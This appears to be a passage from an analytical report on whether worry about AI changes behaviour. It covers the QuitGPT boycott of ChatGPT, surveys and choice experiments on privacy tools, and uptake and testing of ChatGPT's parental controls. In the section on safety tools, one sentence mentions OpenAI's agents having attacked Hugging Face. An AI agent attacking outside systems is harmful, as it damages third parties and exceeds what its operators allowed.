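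Some people may still have given up AI altogether. The market grew by about 3% a month from September to February. At that rate, it would have grown by about 6% from February to April, but it grew by only 3.8%. People quitting could explain part of the shortfall, but growth also slows as a young market gets larger, and it is impossible to tell the two apart from the totals.

### Other reasons for the change

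The jump on 28 February is hard to attribute to anything except the deal and the reaction to it. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% the same day. Claude's downloads rose by 37% and 51%, while those of Google's Gemini, which wasn't part of the dispute, rose by 9% over the same period. A general rise in demand for chatbots therefore explains little of Claude's gain.

However, the United States also launched strikes on Iran that day, 28 February, which may have made people angrier about a military contract than they would have been a week earlier. The effects of the deal, the war, the news coverage and the boycott campaign can't be separated, because all of them reached people over the same weekend.

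The longer decline in ChatGPT's share is much weaker evidence of a boycott. Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia data showing that ChatGPT's share of US app users had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. By April it was 38.1%. It would have been about 39% if it had kept losing the same number of points each month, or about 41% if it had kept losing the same percentage of its share. That leaves only one to three points to attribute to the boycott and everything else that was new in those months.

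Claude was also getting a lot of publicity before the dispute peaked. During the Super Bowl in February, Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude was 42nd in the App Store before the advertisements and stayed in the top ten afterwards. The dispute appears to have played a larger role in Sensor Tower's ranking, where Claude climbed more than 20 places from 22 February to reach first on the 28th.

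Payment records show an early rise too. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that, in card data from about 28 million US consumers, growth in new Claude subscribers was steepest between late January and the end of February. That period includes the advertisements, the new products and the public argument with the Pentagon. The New Consumer, using another firm's card data, dates the upturn to around the end of 2025. Neither dataset covers people on free plans, who could switch most easily.

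Party politics was another motive. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", which probably made it more appealing to some of his opponents. Futurism describes a software developer, Alfred Stephen, who cancelled ChatGPT because of Brockman's donation, calling it "the straw that broke the camel's back". Someone like him appears in the data as a person acting on concern about AI, although he objected to a donation by the company's president. Other users were unhappy that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, a popular older model.

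Academics have published little about the episode so far. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge in downloads shows a real match between Anthropic's mission and market demand. That is possible, but the paper doesn't test whether advertising, politics or ChatGPT's existing decline could explain the surge instead. A survey of people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend, which asked for their reasons before suggesting any, would have been more informative than the download figures.

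Later figures suggest the boycott was a small part of Claude's growth. In October 2026, Claude had 11.7% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots and ChatGPT had 56.6%, according to Similarweb estimates in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). By then the Pentagon dispute was eight months old, so most of what users knew about either product came from other sources.

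### Why quitting was easy

The campaign gave people a specific company to blame, whereas worry about AI in general has no obvious target. People who disliked OpenAI's military contract knew which app to delete, and they could not resolve their objection by keeping the app and changing its settings.

People who left ChatGPT could also switch to another chatbot for free. QuitGPT directed them to Claude and Gemini, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a user survey in which satisfaction was similar across the leading chatbots. Claude did worse than ChatGPT on interface and speed, but most everyday tasks didn't depend on one company's product.

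A person can also delete an app alone, in a single step, without learning anything about AI policy. The same opinion piece that asked for ten seconds, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT*, argued that successful boycotts required something as simple as buying another brand of coffee.

A chatbot can be harder to replace than coffee, though. TechRadar's *QuitGPT* pointed out that many people have built ChatGPT into their work and private lives. A regular user may have months of saved conversations, and the chatbot may have stored details about her job and family. Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing such information into Claude, and users posted guides to moving, both of which made switching easier. Heavy users still had the most to lose by leaving, so light users probably left more readily. If so, uninstalls would overstate the boycott's effect on how much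 people used ChatGPT.

The pressure also seems to have had some effect on OpenAI, which amended its contract within days. But critics in the press were demanding changes at the same time, and the published accounts don't show how much the loss of users influenced the decision.

### Surveillance and weapons, not extinction

Amodei's refusal did not mention human extinction, and it used the word "existential" only once, about the importance of using AI to defend democracies. Cummings objected to AI weapons because chatbots make mistakes that could kill civilians and soldiers, not because they might go rogue. The people who responded to this coverage were reacting to surveillance, war, a political donation or some mixture of these, so their behaviour is very weak evidence of how people would respond to a warning of extinction.

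Switching from ChatGPT to Claude would also do little to address that fear, because it moves money and attention from one company developing advanced AI to another. Someone who believes the whole industry is heading for catastrophe might reasonably prefer the company she thinks is more careful, but switching would leave most of the danger she fears in place.

In September 2026, an industry critic called for a boycott that did rest on catastrophic risk. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) cited the warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and urged the public to boycott all generative AI. He asked much more of people than QuitGPT did, because he did not single out one company or offer a replacement chatbot.

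Momentic reports that visits to Claude rose by 24% in October, the month after Marcus's appeal. Visits might have risen faster without the warnings, and the appeal may have reached few Claude users. But if a boycott over extinction began that autumn, it was too small to stop the growth of Anthropic, whose own scientist had given the warning.

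## Whether concern leads people to use safety tools

People who are worried about AI can use a safety tool instead of leaving a chatbot such as ChatGPT. This often means changing a setting. Most of the evidence on whether they do this comes from surveys in which people report their own behaviour. The best record of real choices comes from an experiment on digital wallets, which did not involve AI.

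### What each tool protects against

| Tool | What it does | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | Tells a company not to train its models on a person's conversations | Loss of privacy |
| Temporary chat | Keeps a conversation out of the saved history | Loss of privacy |
| Parental controls | Limit what a child can do with a chatbot, and when | Harm to children |
| AI-content detector | Estimates whether a text or picture came from AI | Deception and cheating |
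| Provenance label | Attaches a record of how someone made or edited a file | Deception |

None of these tools protects anyone from loss of control over advanced AI. No setting in a ChatGPT account would have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. Opting out of training also does not noticeably slow AI development, because one person's conversations are a negligible part of a company's training data.

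Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can act on that fear mainly through civic action, such as voting, writing to a representative, joining a campaign or signing a petition. The use of safety tools can show whether people act on worries about privacy or children, but it is a poor test of whether they act on fear of extinction.

A company first has to offer a safety tool (availability). People then have to know about it (awareness), switch it on (activation) and leave it on (continued use). Concerned people can't use a tool that doesn't exist, and concern does little to make people use a tool they have never heard of unless they are concerned enough to look for one.

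The surveys and experiments discussed below cover privacy settings and parental controls, not whether worried people check if pictures or essays were made by AI. Even good data on the use of AI detectors would be hard to interpret, because a teacher who runs every essay through one may be worried about cheating rather than about AI in general.

### Concern, knowledge and five privacy tools

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults, recruited through Prolific, in June 2026. All of them had used an AI assistant in the month before the survey. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands track how AI assistants describe them.

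Just over 80% were concerned (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) about how companies use their conversations. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on what they type. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Comparing the 80% with the 18% makes people look more apathetic than they are, because paying requires more of them than most actions do. In each age group, only a quarter to two-fifths of users had any paid plan.

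The figure for knowledge is more revealing. If concern and knowledge are unrelated, the share of users who are concerned but don't know the policy is:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

About half of all users would then be worried about their data without knowing one of the main things that companies do with it.

Zou also counted how many of five protective tools each person reported using: temporary chats, deleting the history, memory controls, using an assistant without signing in, and a paid plan chosen for privacy. In a regression holding the other measured factors constant, people who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more tools than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern was associated with 0.17 more tools.

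Zou concludes that "action is gated by knowledge, not concern". The regression doesn't support such a sharp contrast. Knowledge has two levels and concern has five, so comparing all of the first with a single step of the second makes concern look weak. A two-point difference in concern goes with about as many extra tools as knowing the policy does:

2 × 0.167 = 0.334, compared with 0.341

Another way to compare knowledge and concern is to divide each estimate by its standard error, which gives 6.1 for knowledge and 5.8 for concern. Each therefore accounts for roughly the same amount of the variation in tool use. Neither accounts for much, since the whole model explains only 18%.

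Zou's argument about age is stronger. Knowledge of training policies halves from the youngest users to the oldest, while concern stays about the same, so concern cannot explain why older people use fewer safety tools. Concern can still help explain why some people use more of them than others of the same age.

Using the tools could also be how people learn about the policy. Someone who opens the settings to delete her history, for example, may come across the training switch. The count also leaves out the training opt-out, so if people who learn about training respond in the obvious way, by opting out, the regression doesn't capture that.

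People who had stopped using AI because of privacy worries could not take part in the survey, so it may understate the effect of concern on behaviour.

These results allow a rough guess at what an alarming message could achieve. The largest rise in concern in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies was 15% of the scale, which would be 0.6 points on Zou's. If a message about data raised concern by that much, and if concern really causes tool use at the rate in the regression, the average increase would be:

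0.6 × 0.167 = 0.10 tools

That is one extra tool for every ten readers. A message about extinction would probably achieve less.

### How choices between plans yield a dollar value

Zou also estimated how much people would pay for privacy. Each participant made six choices, each time picking one of two invented subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied the price and features independently and at random so that the effect of each could be estimated separately.

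The analysis gives each plan a score. A feature that people dislike lowers the score by a fixed amount, and so does each extra dollar of price. The model, called a conditional logit, turns the scores of two plans, V₁ and V₂, into the probability that someone who picks one of them picks the first:

probability = e^V₁ ÷ (e^V₁ + e^V₂)

If the plans are identical, each has a 50% chance. Removing human review from one of them raises its chance by about 11.6 percentage points. Each extra dollar a month lowers it by about 1.036 points, which Zou rounds to 1. The price rise that would bring the choice back to even is therefore:

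11.6 ÷ 1.036 = 11.2, or $11.20 a month

Using the same method, Zou estimated that people valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training on their conversations at $2.97. People apparently mind having a stranger read their conversations much more than having a model trained on them. The value they placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks they did not consider sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

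The $11.20 is hypothetical, because participants chose between plans without paying for them. The side-by-side comparison also drew attention to human review, which many people may never think about when they subscribe. Zou left out the choices in which people rejected both plans. If high prices put those people off, the dollar values are too high for users as a whole. The order of the three values is more believable than the amounts, and Zou also treats them as relative.

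In these choices, the most concerned participants valued avoiding training at nearly $7 a month, more than twice the average, and avoiding human review at more than $15. Concern may therefore influence people's survey choices more than their actual settings.

ChatGPT has a free setting that lets users opt out of training, and changing it takes perhaps a minute. Based on participants' answers, opting out would be worth an average of $2.97 a month, or about $36 a year. Participants who don't use the setting may not know about it, may not want to look for it, or may value privacy less than their answers implied.

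### Small frictions and the privacy paradox

The "privacy paradox" is researchers' name for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do to protect it. Studies have described such a gap since at least 2001, but *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* notes that academics and policymakers still disagree about how privacy concerns affect what people share. One reason to doubt that the gap is a paradox is that people can care about privacy without thinking every protection is worth the effort. A person can sincerely dislike a company's use of her data and reasonably decide that spending ten minutes in a settings menu is too much trouble.

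In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents said chatbot data was sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents also rejected giving up personal data for better chatbot features, and benefits worth $200 did not persuade them to give AI agents unrestricted access.

Real choices can look quite different. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), part of a project launched in 2014 to encourage students to try Bitcoin. The students had to choose a digital wallet, and the options differed in how well they protected users from surveillance by companies, the government and the public.

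Athey and colleagues randomly varied the order in which the wallets appeared. This small change affected which wallets students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Small rewards also made students much less likely to protect their friends' privacy. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

Athey and colleagues found that giving students more information about privacy trade-offs did not stop them from acting against their preferences. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017), the first version of the study, reports that reassuring but irrelevant information made students less likely to avoid surveillance. The experiment raises a difficulty for Zou, who treats weak privacy protection as an information problem and suggests that disclosure and better defaults would help.

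The experiment is better evidence of causation than Zou's regression, although MIT students choosing Bitcoin wallets are an unusual group. The studies also differ in the information involved. Zou's concerns learning that a company trains on your conversations, while the experiment had students read about trade-offs just before choosing a wallet. Together, the studies support changing the defaults more strongly than giving people more information.

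A small study of students using a chatbot shows how reassurance might work. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) showed participants a panel of privacy tools that included a training opt-out. Four opted out and five kept the default, which allowed training. One of the five first said they would opt out, but decided to keep sharing after reading a description like ChatGPT's own.

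The students' reasons also show why concern doesn't reliably predict whether someone will change a single setting. One student who opted out trusted the company to keep its promise, and another doubted that opting out would make much difference. One who stayed in had already removed most of the sensitive details from the conversation, which may protect privacy better than opting out. There were too few students to estimate how many people opt out in general. They were also shown the switch, whereas most users would have to find it.

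None of the message experiments in the earlier sections recorded whether a warning led people to use a safety tool, though Social Change Lab counted signatures on a petition. Athey and colleagues recorded real choices but did not test a warning about AI. To combine the two approaches, researchers could show half of a sample of chatbot users a warning about how companies use conversations, give half of each group a direct link to the opt-out, and record who opted out. If the link made more difference than the warning, inconvenience would be a bigger obstacle than lack of concern.

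### Parental controls from launch to daily use

OpenAI made parental controls available to all ChatGPT users in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent sends an invitation to link accounts, which the teenager must accept. Linking automatically reduces violent, sexual and some other kinds of content. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and image generation, and opt the teenager's conversations out of training. Training on those conversations continues unless someone switches it off, according to Bonifacic's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* (2026).

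Many parents don't know that their children use AI, so they may see no need for parental controls. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 US parents of 13- to 17-year-olds. 51% said their teenager used chatbots and about three in ten weren't sure, while 64% of teenagers said they used them. In France, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI tools every week, but only 26% of their parents realised it, according to a June 2026 YouGov survey reported in The News International's *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds*.

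Only 18% of American parents told Pew that they would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Yet about four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, and more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety.

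A later survey is more encouraging. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports that 90% of parents had discussed chatbot safety with their teenager in the past year. The institute surveyed parents in July and August 2026, so more families may have had the conversation by then. But it included only parents of teenagers who use chatbots, while Pew also surveyed parents whose child did not use them or who did not know about their child's use.

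In the same survey, 89% of parents said a warning would be helpful when a teenager asks a chatbot a concerning question. ChatGPT's parental controls already include alerts for some dangerous situations, but the 89% figure doesn't show how many of these parents had linked an account to use these controls.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of linked accounts. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, includes among its unknowns how many parents and teenagers have signed up. In 2025, FOSI's *Connected and Protected* called parental controls "underutilized" after a survey of 1,000 American children and 1,000 of their parents, but that survey covered online safety in general. Without activation figures, nobody can tell whether worried parents are more likely than others to use the controls in ChatGPT.

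OpenAI has since made some of the protection automatic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a system that places users in a teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. A teenager can therefore get these safeguards even if nobody in the family is worried, which will make the number of protected accounts a less reliable sign of parents' concern.

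The parental controls still depend on linked accounts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can unlink them at any time, though the parent is notified if the teenager does. Parents can't read their child's conversations. FOSI found that 84% of teenagers would accept a parent checking their chatbot history, so some families might agree to closer supervision than ChatGPT allows.

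The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports OpenAI's figure that in nearly half of the conversations where teenagers saw a reminder to take a break, they did so or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations would have ended that soon anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the reminders had any effect.

A tool can also fail after a family has set it up correctly. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT. The institute reports that its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering a parental alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the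 teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13.

OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the controls were working. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts long enough for the controls to work, and that none of those accounts produced a timely alert. Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the original controls, and its institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it tests.

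When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, a small team of people reviews the situation before the company alerts a parent. Human review was the feature that Zou's adult participants most wanted to avoid, so a parent who worries about both privacy and self-harm may have to decide which matters more.
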